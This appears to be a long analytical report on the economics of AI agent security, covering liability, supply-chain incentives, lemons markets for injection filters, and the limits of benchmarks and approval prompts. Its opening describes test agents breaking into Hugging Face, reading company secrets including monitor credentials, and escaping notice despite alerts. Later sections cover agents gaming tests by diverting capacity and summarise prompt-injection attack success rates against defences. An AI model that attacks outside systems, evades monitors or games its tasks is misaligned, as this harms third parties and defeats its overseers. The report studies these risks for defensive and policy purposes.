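OpenAI was also a victim. Its agents read 956 secrets stored on the company's own systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised an alert about the agents.

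Both companies could have acted to prevent the attack. Hugging Face had weaknesses in how it processed datasets, which it closed afterwards. But OpenAI had more chances to act, and earlier ones. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed unauthorised internet access in late May. Constantin adds that staff received a second alert on 27 June and decided that the test did not need to stop.

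OpenAI also had controls that it did not apply to these tests. Its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, already covered most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI knew what the agents had done when it improved the monitors. In a later test, the instructions and surrounding software from the public version of ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI left some safeguards off to find out what the models could do without them. That reason applies less to monitoring, because OpenAI could have monitored the agents without changing the test.

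The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* disputes that the attack was a surprise, calling it entirely foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and was testing them in a flawed environment. The state also cites a claim by OpenAI that the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's August account, however, a security alert on 19 July started the investigation, and staff made the connection to Hugging Face a day later.

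Hugging Face paid for its own clean-up at first. It rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside specialists, and its staff worked around the clock. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, then asked OpenAI to contribute $100 million of computing power for cyber defence. By late July OpenAI had not publicly agreed, and The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* noted that nothing compelled OpenAI to contribute.

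OpenAI also had substantial costs. Experts whom Forlini consulted for *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis that’s costing OpenAI* (2026) estimated that the company's investigation used computing time worth $4 million to $15 million. Some of that computing time may have come out of the existing research budget. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's new safeguards would add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. The company said these safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically, so the incident accounts for only part of their cost.

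Lawsuits may eventually change who pays for such harm. In September a public-interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI for "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). California sued in November. An OpenAI spokesperson said the state was singling the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The group wants a court order, while California also wants OpenAI to pay penalties and give up profits. Neither suit mainly seeks compensation for Hugging Face.

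The incident is a clear example of harm to outsiders, but weaker evidence that OpenAI skipped monitoring *because* outsiders would bear the harm. The company had good reasons of its own to contain agents that could read its secrets, and its staff seem to have misjudged what the early warnings meant. OpenAI also faced unusual pressure to spend afterward. Forlini mentions the legal uncertainty and OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public, which made its reputation especially valuable. A company whose agent quietly damaged a small supplier might not face either of these pressures.

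### Failures between organisations

OpenAI controlled every agent in its tests and could have stopped them all. When agents from several organisations interact, there may be nobody who can stop them all. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for the Australian government and sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share.

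Under *singular governance*, one organisation runs all the agents and can change or stop any of them. Under *federated governance*, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment, such as an online marketplace, and follow agreed rules. In *open environments*, agents meet on public infrastructure where no central authority sets the rules. The closer a deployment is to an open environment, the more of its useful controls depend on shared agreements and public infrastructure, which a single company cannot supply.

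Suppose the parts supplier's agent warns of a shortage, and the manufacturer's agent responds by increasing its order. The supplier's agent treats the larger order as a sign that the shortage is getting worse and issues another warning. By evening, the manufacturer has ordered two years' worth of parts, even though every order stayed within its spending limit and the supplier's agent had permission to send every warning. Each company's log looks normal.

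A joint cap on orders or a log combining both companies' records would limit the damage. Neither company can install these controls alone, and each would like the other to pay for them. Two firms that know each other could probably settle this in their next contract, but on the open internet, the manufacturer may not know whose agent sent the warning.

Reid and colleagues aim to identify gaps that neither markets nor voluntary standards close, but they do not recommend particular policies. They select important risks without estimating how often each occurs, so their framework is more useful for finding who could act than for deciding how much each party should spend. Because it focuses on interactions between agents, it only partly covers cases like the attack on Hugging Face, where the victim did not need to be running an agent.

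### Whether prices can discipline agents

Markets might reduce some of this harm without anyone designing a control for it. An agent that wastes its employer's resources makes the employer poorer, and prices may change as a result, discouraging further waste. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) examines this possibility in a study done at the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks.

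In Pinter's model, each firm gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity, *A*. The agent diverts an amount *b* to an unauthorised task, such as achieving a high test score without producing the software the firm wanted. The remaining capacity does useful work. The agent chooses *b* to maximise

*m* · Π(*A* − *b*) + *f*(*b*),

where Π is the firm's profit from useful work and *f*(*b*) is the agent's reward from the unauthorised task. The factor *m* is the share of profit the firm can expect to keep after allowing for a disaster that hits the whole economy. If a disaster has probability *q* and leaves a fraction ρ of output, then *m* = 1 − *q* + ρ*q*.

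Falling wages discourage agents from diverting more capacity. When agents divert capacity, firms have fewer useful AI services for their workers to work with, so they want to hire less labour and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, so an agent gives up more by diverting another unit and has more reason to stop. Total profit is still lower than it would have been without diversion.

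Shared risk weakens this effect. Pinter assumes that a disaster becomes more likely as agents across the economy divert more capacity. Suppose a disaster would leave 60% of output. If its probability rises from 10% to 30%, *m* falls from 0.96 to 0.88. The expected reward from useful work drops by about 8%, while the reward from the unauthorised task stays the same, so the agent diverts more. This can produce two stable outcomes, as in the game between the manufacturer and its supplier. In one, agents divert little and disasters are unlikely. In the other, widespread diversion makes disasters likely, which encourages more diversion.

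Each firm's owner treats the probability of a disaster as fixed, because one firm hardly affects it. Owners therefore ignore the risk they add for everybody else. In Pinter's basic model they also buy too much AI capacity, and a small coordinated cut would make people better off.

Buying more controls does not necessarily help. In Pinter's model, owners can pay for verification, which reduces an agent's incentive to divert capacity. Audit logs and monitoring are the closest equivalents among the nine controls. If every firm verifies more, agents do more useful work, so firms want more labour and wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which partly cancels the reduction in diversion. Verification also costs money, so human welfare may not rise if firms spend more on it while keeping the same AI capacity. Human welfare can rise if all firms move a little money from AI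 capacity to verification, because this reduces diversion and the risk of disaster without sacrificing useful production.

All this requires the agent to respond to its employer's expected profit and correctly anticipate how many workers the employer will hire, which is a lot to assume of software that processes invoices. Pinter also asked advanced AI models for plausible values to use in the equations. Their central answers led to a single outcome, with relatively little diversion and hardly any additional effect from shared risk. Some of their more pessimistic scenarios led to much larger losses, and answers from AI models are a poor substitute for data on what agents do. The economic model is most useful as a warning that a control which clearly helps one firm may help less when every firm adopts it.

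### The case against market failure

Sceptics think economists often move too quickly from finding harm to outsiders to declaring that a market has failed. Dourado (2012), in *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?*, argues that a market has failed only if people miss a trade that would benefit at least one of them and harm nobody. Under this stricter test, some harm should continue. If one company gains $10 from an activity that costs another $5, stopping it would leave the two $5 worse off in total.

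Dourado builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who pointed out that people can bargain over harm. Suppose a rancher's cattle trample a farmer's crops, and a fence would cost less than the damage. If the rancher is liable, the rancher builds the fence. If not, the farmer can pay for one. As long as their rights are clear and bargaining is cheap, the fence gets built either way. The economist Steven Cheung talked to beekeepers and farmers and found that apple growers routinely paid for pollination, which other economists had cited as a market failure because they thought beekeepers provided it for free.

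A company may also buy a control that protects outsiders simply because the control saves the company more than it costs. If the manufacturer's approval gate cost $28,000 a year, the manufacturer would buy it for the $30,000 it saves, and its customers would be protected without paying. An externality would still exist, but the control would not be underprovided. This may be true of many controls if companies bear most of the losses their agents cause.

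This argument works well for harm to a company's own data. A deployer whose agent deletes its records has a strong reason to pay for backups or tighter permissions, or to bargain with the agent's maker for them. In the Gordon–Loeb example, the parts supplier would be right to spend €34,700 if it had no outsiders to protect. A rule forcing it to spend €79,400 would then distort its choice, costing it another €44,700 to prevent only €22,400 of expected losses. But a company's "own" data often concern other people. The supplier holds its customers' bank details, and Hugging Face was storing datasets for its customers.

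The argument is much weaker for harm to strangers. Before July 2026, Hugging Face had no reason to know about OpenAI's tests, and OpenAI could not have known which companies its agents would reach, so they had nothing to bargain over. Contracts with every possible victim would be impractical, since 1,000 companies would need 499,500 of them to cover every pair. After the attack there were only two main parties, but by late July bargaining had not produced the computing power Delangue wanted.

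Dourado's reply to the problem of numbers is that people often create organisations that make bargaining unnecessary. A bar owner, for example, can choose a smoking rule that suits most customers and recover the cost through the price of drinks. The owner of an agent marketplace could similarly require tight permissions from everyone and charge for the added safety. This is plausible where agents share a marketplace, but strangers on the open internet have no common owner to set the rules.

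On Coase's view, it also matters who could have avoided the harm most cheaply. For this attack, that was probably OpenAI, which already had the monitors. But when Hugging Face repaired its systems, it also protected itself against other attackers, including criminals who would ignore any rule imposed on OpenAI. Making AI companies responsible for all such harm could leave potential victims with too little reason to fix their own weaknesses.

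Pinter's work gives the sceptics some further support. In an example with two industries, a small charge on AI capacity raises welfare when applied to one industry and lowers it when applied to the other. A regulator would need to know which industry it was dealing with and how much harm reached outsiders. Even for the attack on Hugging Face, the most thoroughly investigated case so far, published accounts give a cost for OpenAI's investigation but not for the victims' losses.

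## How responsibility is split between model makers, platforms and deployers

The companies behind an ordinary business agent already have contracts with one another, so they can bargain over safety more easily than strangers can. A model provider trains the language model, and a platform hosts it and sells tools for building agents to deployers such as the manufacturer. One company may play two of these roles. On Coase's view, these companies should be able to agree to build each control wherever it costs least. That is often with the provider or the platform, where building a control once protects every deployer. But the provider or platform may refuse to build it.

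### When building a control once does not pay

Suppose a provider could train its language model to ignore instructions hidden in invoices. The training would cost $200,000 and be worth $100,000 to each of three customers, or $300,000 in total. But the provider would earn only half of that in higher fees. Since $150,000 wouldn't cover the cost, it wouldn't do the training.

The result depends on what it would cost each customer to build a filter alone. If each can build an equally good one for $80,000, all three will do so. They end up just as safe, but they spend $240,000 in total on something the provider could have built for $200,000. If a filter would cost each customer $120,000, nobody builds one, even though its total value exceeds the provider's cost.

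With five customers, the provider would earn $250,000, so it would do the work. A provider with thousands of customers therefore has a good reason to build defences that nearly all of them need. The problem is probably worst for controls that only a few customers value, such as a payment cap that follows one country's banking rules.

### Tsoy's model of an AI supply chain

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Nikita Tsoy of Sofia University analyses this problem for one provider and several competing firms. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The companies act in this order:

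1. The provider chooses how much to invest in safety, which Tsoy measures by the number of examples it collects for safety training.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for access to the language model.
3. Each firm chooses how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The firms decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

If the provider collects *n* examples and a firm adds *k* of its own, a simple version of Tsoy's formula puts the firm's cost per unit of output, including accidents, at

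*a* + *b* / (*k* + √*n*),

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained language model and *b* measures how much poor training adds. The square root is there because the provider's examples are less relevant to any one firm's work. Here, 10,000 of them help a travel agency as much as 100 of its own.

Each firm has a target level of safety and makes up whatever the provider left undone. Suppose there are 100 firms with a target of 100, every example costs the same to collect, and the provider captures half the value of its work. The provider will then collect 625 examples, which count as 25 for each firm, and each firm will add 75. It would be cheapest for the industry if the provider collected 2,500 and each firm added 50. Every firm reaches 100 either way, but the industry collects 8,125 examples in the first case and 7,500 in the second. When the provider underinvests, the industry therefore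 wastes money, but its products are no less safe as long as the firms fill the gap. If the provider does all the safety work, underinvesting can also make the products less safe.

The firms would collectively be willing to pay the provider to do more, but each negotiates its own fee after the provider has already spent the money. A firm therefore doesn't have to cover that cost and only has to give the provider a share of what access is worth to the firm. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

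How a provider charges for its model also affects how much it invests in safety. A fee for each token, or fragment of text, raises a firm's cost of serving each customer and weakens it against its rivals. Each dollar of these fees therefore reduces the firm's profit by more than a dollar, so the provider can extract less from the firm and invests less in safety than it would under a flat subscription. Competition between providers may not raise that investment, since in Tsoy's extension to several providers, fees fall but safety investment stays the same.

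Competing firms, by contrast, can invest more in safety than is best for their industry's profits. A travel agency whose chatbot causes fewer accidents has lower costs and can win customers from its rivals. Many of those customers come from other agencies, so the industry gains much less than the agency does. Tsoy rates the similarity of the firms' products from 0 to 1. At 0.8, the simple formula implies that two firms aim for about 29% more safety than would maximise their combined profit, and that ten firms aim for about 2.6 times as much as would maximise theirs. Each of the ten still aims for less safety than each of the two, because stiffer competition leaves them less profit to protect.

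The same supply chain can therefore have too little safety work upstream and, judged by profits, too much downstream. But profits are a poor guide to what is best for everyone. When Tsoy adds the benefit consumers get from the products, the two firms in this example invest too little and the ten still invest too much. That measure still leaves out the harm accidents do to consumers, and including it usually raises the best level of investment if training is good at preventing accidents.

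Tsoy's results cover everyday errors that become less frequent with more training data, not catastrophes. In the basic version of the analysis, deployers bear all accident costs, so accidents affect the provider only through its fees. Tsoy finds that moving some of those costs to the provider raises its fees to compensate and changes nothing else, but real contracts may not adjust so smoothly. Sandboxes and approval gates are software rather than training data, so the general argument about shared costs applies to them better than the exact formulas do.

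### How a weak safety rule can backfire

If upstream companies do too little about safety, a regulator might require deployers to meet a minimum standard. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found that a weak standard can make products less safe. They analyse a generalist, which builds a technology to some level of safety, and a specialist, which adapts the technology and can make it safer.

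In the simplest case, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the amount it adds. If they split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25, the final level is 0.5, and each earns 0.1875. Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly below its current level. The generalist can stop contributing, because the specialist must reach 0.49 with or without help, and safety falls to 0.49. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245. The specialist's profit falls almost to zero, but it still earns more than it would by withdrawing.

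Safety can still fall if the companies bargain over the revenue split after they learn of the rule. In Laufer and colleagues' example, the generalist then does half the work in return for 88% of the revenue, and safety is again 0.49. The drop is tiny, but they prove that whenever costs take this form and the two companies share revenue, some weak rule on the specialist alone will reduce safety.

Rules for both companies can work much better. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than it did without any rule. The companies could not have achieved this by promising to meet those levels, because once the generalist had reached 0.5, the specialist would have earned more by leaving the product below 1.

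Tsoy finds no such backfiring, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' cost formula and their simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain probably matters most. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies fix their shares before either invests, so a generalist that invests less keeps the same percentage. In Tsoy's, the provider negotiates after investing. If it invests less, its customers have more work to do and will pay less for access. A rule that requires less than customers already do gives the provider no new advantage.

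Many deployers buy access to a finished language model at its current price, which is closer to Tsoy's case, while a developer with a long-term revenue-sharing agreement is closer to the other case. Both results come from equations rather than data on real companies, so a regulator should treat the backfire result as a reason to check how upstream companies get paid before setting a rule for deployers alone.

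### Who is responsible on paper

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit supported by companies that build advanced AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) calls agent security a shared responsibility and describes the roles of five groups:

- *Developers* of the underlying language models anticipate how customers will use them and work on defences against prompt injection.
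- *Deployers* run agents in sandboxes, keep permissions narrow, watch for unusual behaviour and, where appropriate, keep audit logs.
- *Tooling and harness providers* supply components that the first two groups build into their systems.
- *Third parties*, such as online shops that agents visit, may be able to detect what an agent has authority to do.
- *Users* decide what to use an agent for and how much access to give it.

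The Frontier Model Forum gives deployers the longest list of practical controls. It describes what harness providers sell but assigns them no security duties, so a provider could sell a framework that keeps no log without failing any duty on the list. This gap is odd, given that the Forum also calls the harness a natural place for monitoring, logging and enforcement because the agent's actions pass through it.

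Large platforms usually divide responsibility in their own documents by how finished the product is. Microsoft takes operational responsibility for the whole of a ready-made product such as its Copilot assistant, but shares it with customers who build on its Azure cloud. Those customers need a safety system that inspects what goes into the language model and what passes between it and other software. Microsoft suggests its own content-safety service as one option.

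Amazon's cloud business, AWS, draws a similar line. *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which covers AWS's platform for running agents, makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. AWS's *Prompt injection security* makes customers responsible for dealing with prompt injection. AWS offers a filter, which customers have to attach to their agent, and a check on user input, which they have to turn on.

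AWS justifies this by comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into, say, a website's search box. AWS supplies secure databases, and customers are responsible for writing applications that reject such commands. The comparison is weak in that programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the user's text to the database separately from the commands, while language models read instructions and data as the same stream of text. *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum's submission to the US government's AI standards centre, calls prompt injection an unsolved weakness of the models themselves. AWS is therefore making customers responsible for preventing a problem they can reduce but not fix.

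OpenAI's terms also give customers broad responsibility. Business customers are responsible for all activity under their accounts, and anyone who builds a custom version of ChatGPT must ensure that any outside service connected to it follows OpenAI's developer terms. In September 2026 the company added terms for Dots, its autonomous agents. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, they require users to give clear instructions, set appropriate limits and monitor what the agent does. Users are also liable for the transactions it makes. People who bought an agent to save time may not monitor it, whereas a large company can assign someone to do so.

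Contracts further down the chain can change this allocation. Loyal Agents, a comparison of AI companies' consumer terms from April 2026, points out that a business selling an agent can accept duties to its own customers that the model provider has refused. The parts supplier might buy its agent from a software firm that promises to refund mistaken payments. That firm would have a strong reason to add a spending limit, even if the provider's terms stayed the same.

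### What each company can know

Some of this division makes sense because the companies know different things. The right limit depends on the job, as with the guardrails that builder platforms leave to customers. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an agent that submits a hotel receipt, which is rejected because it exceeds the employer's nightly limit. Neither the agent nor the company that trained it has that figure.

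A deployer's setup of an agent can also defeat protections that worked well in the provider's tests. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deploying agents without robust authentication, or using them for work outside their intended design, creates ways to reach data that the language model's safety filters were never meant to protect. For example, if the manufacturer connected its invoice agent to the payroll system, the provider would have no way of knowing. For much the same reason, Anthropic asks its customers to think carefully about which tools, data and permissions they give an agent.

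Deployers have the opposite problem. The manufacturer knows its own payment rules but cannot inspect how the provider trained the language model or predict how it will respond to an untested instruction. The same input can produce different outputs, so an agent that passes a test once may fail it later. The manufacturer also cannot easily compare providers. Anthropic says that companies test their agents' resistance to prompt injection with their own methods, and that nobody independently verifies the results.

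Companies can often avoid this problem by separating a control's mechanism from its settings. A framework's developers could write the code that blocks payments above a cap without knowing that the manufacturer's cap should be $10,000. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) describes one such arrangement. Customers specify which actions their agents may take, and AWS supplies filters that can check the output of each permitted action for prompt injection and leaks of sensitive data. Customers still have to choose sensible permissions.

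The knowledge problem is therefore a good reason for a platform not to choose the manufacturer's payment cap, but a poor reason not to offer a cap that the manufacturer can set. The example of the provider with three customers better explains why a platform might not offer one, because the company that could write the code once may not expect to earn enough from it.

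## Why the value of a control is hard to prove

A company that can build a control once for thousands of deployers still has to persuade them to pay for it. Suppose two firms offer the manufacturer an injection filter. One catches most attacks and the other catches hardly any, but both have impressive test scores and well-known customers. If the manufacturer cannot tell them apart, it has no reason to pay more for the better one, and that filter's seller may not be able to afford to keep it effective.

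### Used cars and injection filters

The economist George Akerlof analysed this problem in the used-car market. Anderson and Moore give a numerical example. A town has 50 good used cars for sale, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. The sellers know which cars are lemons, but the buyers do not. A car picked at random is worth $1,500 on average, so buyers might offer that much. But nobody with a $2,000 car will sell it for $1,500, so only lemons remain for sale and the price falls to about $1,000.

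The same thing can happen to filters. Say a good filter would save the manufacturer $50,000 a year and costs $35,000 a year to supply, mostly because the seller pays experts to keep attacking it. A poor filter saves $10,000 and costs $5,000. If half the filters on sale are good and the manufacturer can't tell which, a filter is worth $30,000 to it on average, which is less than a good one costs to supply. The seller of a good filter then has to leave the market or, more likely, dismiss the experts and sell a poor filter too. No outsider is harmed in this example, and the manufacturer would have paid $40,000 for the good filter if it could have recognised one.

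A lemons market does not always collapse. If 80% of the filters were good, the average filter would be worth $42,000 and good sellers could stay in business. Even when the market does collapse, lemons still sell at the lemon price, so the Agent Security Index's listing of 17 filters and similar products is not evidence that buyers can get a good one.

A further difficulty is that the seller of an agent control may not know how well it works. Anderson and Moore point out that often "even the vendor does not know how secure its software is." A car owner who knows the car is sound can let a mechanic inspect it, but a filter's seller may know exactly how many of 10,000 recorded attacks it blocks and still have no idea how it will do against an attack written next month. Buyers then learn little from the seller's confidence, even when it is honest, and a rule against false advertising does not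 help much when the seller believes the advertisement.

### Why experience teaches slowly

The manufacturer would learn little about whether the filter works by using it, even for ten years. Suppose 2% of firms that run agents have a serious incident each year, and a good filter halves that to 1%. A firm's chance of getting through ten years without an incident is then 82% without the filter and 90% with it. A firm that started out 50% sure its filter worked would be only about 53% sure after ten years without an incident.

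Combining many firms' experience helps, but it takes a lot of firms. Imagine a trial that gives the filter to half of them at random and compares the two groups after a year. The usual formula for the number of firms needed in each group is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the incident rates without and with the filter. Setting *z*₁ to 1.96 limits to 5% the chance of finding a difference when the filter does nothing. Setting *z*₂ to 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real halving. With rates of 0.02 and 0.01,

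*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.01² = 7.84 × 295 ≈ 2,300.

The trial therefore needs about 4,600 firms, and its result depends on roughly 46 incidents in one group and 23 in the other. Telling two decent filters apart is much harder. If one reduced the rate to 1% and the other to 0.8%, each group would need about 35,000 firms.

A five-year trial would need only about 470 firms in each group, but both the filter and the attacks would have changed by the end. Frequent failures are much easier to study. If the filter cut the yearly failure rate from 20% to 10%, about 200 firms in each group would be enough. Spam is so frequent that office workers can judge a spam filter within a week.

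The 2% is only an assumption, and real data would be harder to interpret than data from a trial. Careful firms are probably more likely to buy filters and would have had fewer incidents anyway, so comparing buyers with non-buyers would make the filters look more effective than they are. Firms also have reasons to keep incidents quiet. An insurer that handles claims from thousands of firms can learn more than any one of them.

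### What test scores leave out

Waiting for incidents takes too long, so researchers and sellers test filters against collections of known attacks, called benchmarks. The most common score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get an agent to do what the attacker wants. Benchmarks are quick and cheap to run, but their attacks stay the same, while a real attacker can see what failed and try something else.

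The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, and reported the results in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* in January 2025. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the best new attack that specialists developed for that particular model succeeded 81% of the time. Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate on five tasks, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

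That model is now old, but researchers have since found similar gaps. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares several defences on a small language model. On average, the most successful fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. Adaptive attacks worked up to 50% of the time against some defences that had low rates on the fixed tests.

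Some defences hold up better against adapted attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that adapting attacks more than doubled their success rate against DRIFT, a defence built into the system around the model, but only from 3.9% to 9.0% on one Google model. A buyer might reasonably want DRIFT at either rate, but a low attack success rate on a fixed test does not show whether adapted attacks would succeed 9% or 50% of the time.

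A filter may also score well because its training data included the test material. *GuardNet* (2026) describes a filter with a perfect score on a benchmark that overlapped with public data. On 200 new examples, it caught none of the harmful ones. Some of that drop may reflect a change of task, because the new examples tested for harmful content in general. But *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which covers ten guardrail models, also reports a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts and suggests that the training data may have included public test material. *PIArena* (2026) reports that defences which do well on one benchmark often fail on others, so a seller who can choose the benchmark can usually find one that makes its product look good.

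Even a careful test can mislead a buyer. Anthropic's Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which an automatic check reviews each action so that the user does not have to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test by an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each and kept them hidden from Anthropic beforehand. None of the attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. A few weeks later, Constantin's *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (2026) reported that an outside researcher's attacks had succeeded up to 80% of the time. Anthropic replied that the product was working as designed. The two results can both be true, because blocking every attack in 72 scenarios is weak evidence that the product will block attacks outside them.

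The test also shows very little about auto mode itself. With all permission checks switched off, the same attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average. Auto mode could hardly improve on that, so nearly all the good result came from the models. *AutoDojo* warns that academic tests of defences can also confuse a model's own resistance to attacks with the effect of the defence.

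### Costs that show up on the first day

A buyer can measure a control's drawbacks, such as delays and false alarms, much sooner than the losses it prevents. These drawbacks can be small. The small filter in *AgentRedBench* (2026) adds about 39 milliseconds to each tool response and raised no false alarms on a realistic sample of harmless material. *StepGuard* (2026) uses a larger AI model to check every tool call, which adds about 2.5 seconds to a task, or 7% of its running time.

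Stricter designs can be much slower. In tests described in *ToolFence* (2026), an undefended agent averaged 6.3 seconds per task. The average rose to 10.3 seconds with ToolFence, which sends only unexpected actions to an AI reviewer, and to 81.7 seconds with CaMeL, which strictly isolates the agent from untrusted material. For an employee who waits for 50 such tasks a day, ToolFence would add a little over three minutes and CaMeL about an hour. CaMeL also finished less of the work. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that CaMeL was severely less useful when it ran on an older, fairly weak model, though it might do better on a stronger one.

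Approval gates require people's attention, and people respond by giving less of it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. The same users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them.

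Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. About 17% of testers refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not protecting their own files, and Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was about to make auto mode the default. The decline within a session is harder to attribute to these incentives, since they applied throughout.

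People did much better in a shorter and plainer test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The table compares three ways of giving permission.

| | Person approves every action | AI model reviews, person decides the rest | Person sets rules in advance |
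|---|---|---|---|
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts during the day | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Setting rules in advance reduced the number of prompts but gave the weakest protection. For each type of action, participants could allow it, forbid it or have the agent ask each time, and they chose "ask" for 81% of their rules. When the agent asked about an excess action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. The simulations in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) also suggest that cutting prompts helps only if the important ones remain.

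Some users turn off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review was a factor in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Vendors can easily mistake this behaviour for growing trust in the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may instead reflect habit, tiredness or a deadline.

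Convenience is also easier to measure than safety. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode propose about 25% more code changes. Adopters may have been more productive to begin with, but a manager can see that number within a month.

### An experiment with AI lemons

Better information should help buyers. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, January 2026) reports an experiment that tested how much. In it, 330 people made 30 decisions each, such as whether a hotel review was genuine or a loan application should succeed. For each decision, they could rely on their own judgement or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, called lemons, only 15%. Earlier studies suggested that people alone would be right about 55% of the time.

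The researchers set the share of lemons at 30%, 60% or 90%. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label, which showed a high score for every good system but also for a third of the lemons. With 60% lemons, a system picked at random had a 40% chance of being good. Four of the six systems with a high score were good, so picking one of those raised the chance to 67%. A final group faced 90% lemons but also saw a data-quality score that identified the one good system with certainty.

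The accuracy label helped people choose better systems but did not make them delegate more often. With the label, people earned clearly more when 30% or 60% of the systems were lemons, and it offset nearly all of the harm from doubling the share of lemons. At 90%, the label made no reliable difference to earnings. People with full information avoided the lemons but still delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, which cost them about a fifth of what they could have earned.

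Participants without labels learned little about how common lemons were, even though they found out after every decision whether the answer was right. A company using an injection filter gets far less feedback. The result for full information also suggests that some buyers would hesitate even if they knew a filter's quality for certain.

Prices in the experiment were fixed and sellers could not withdraw, so it tested how buyers cope with lemons but not whether good products disappear. Participants were also buying help with a decision, and people may behave differently when buying protection against a rare loss, where they can't tell a filter that has had nothing to block from one that doesn't work.

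### Agents that advertise themselves

Buyers of this kind may soon include agents. The Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol let agents find and use outside tools or other agents. Mittal (2026) points out in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* that listings under these protocols describe how to call a skill but not how often it works. An agent that summarises contracts badly can publish the same listing as one that does it well. Errors also build up when agents delegate to one another. If three agents in a chain are each right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, the final answer is right 61% of the time.

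According to Mittal, honest listings can survive only if the extra cost of passing off a poor agent as reliable exceeds what its provider gains by doing so. Today that cost is close to zero, because anyone can write anything in a listing. A customer could raise it by setting tasks with known answers, keeping records of past work, or requiring a bond that the provider forfeits after a serious failure.

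In Mittal's simulation, reliable agents are right 92% of the time and poor ones 55%. Without checks, almost every provider stops paying for reliability. When *c* is 1.5 times *g*, about 58% of them keep paying. Mittal wrote these incentives into the simulation, so it illustrates the argument but doesn't test it on real agents.

The argument also has a gap at the point most important for agent controls. The mathematical model assumes that each provider knows whether its agent is reliable, although Mittal stresses that an agent can be sincerely wrong about its own abilities. A provider that does not know whether its agent is reliable cannot compare *c* with *g*. A bond might still motivate it to find out, but only if a good test exists. The scheme also works poorly if a provider can abandon a bad reputation by registering under a new name.

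### Which controls a buyer can check

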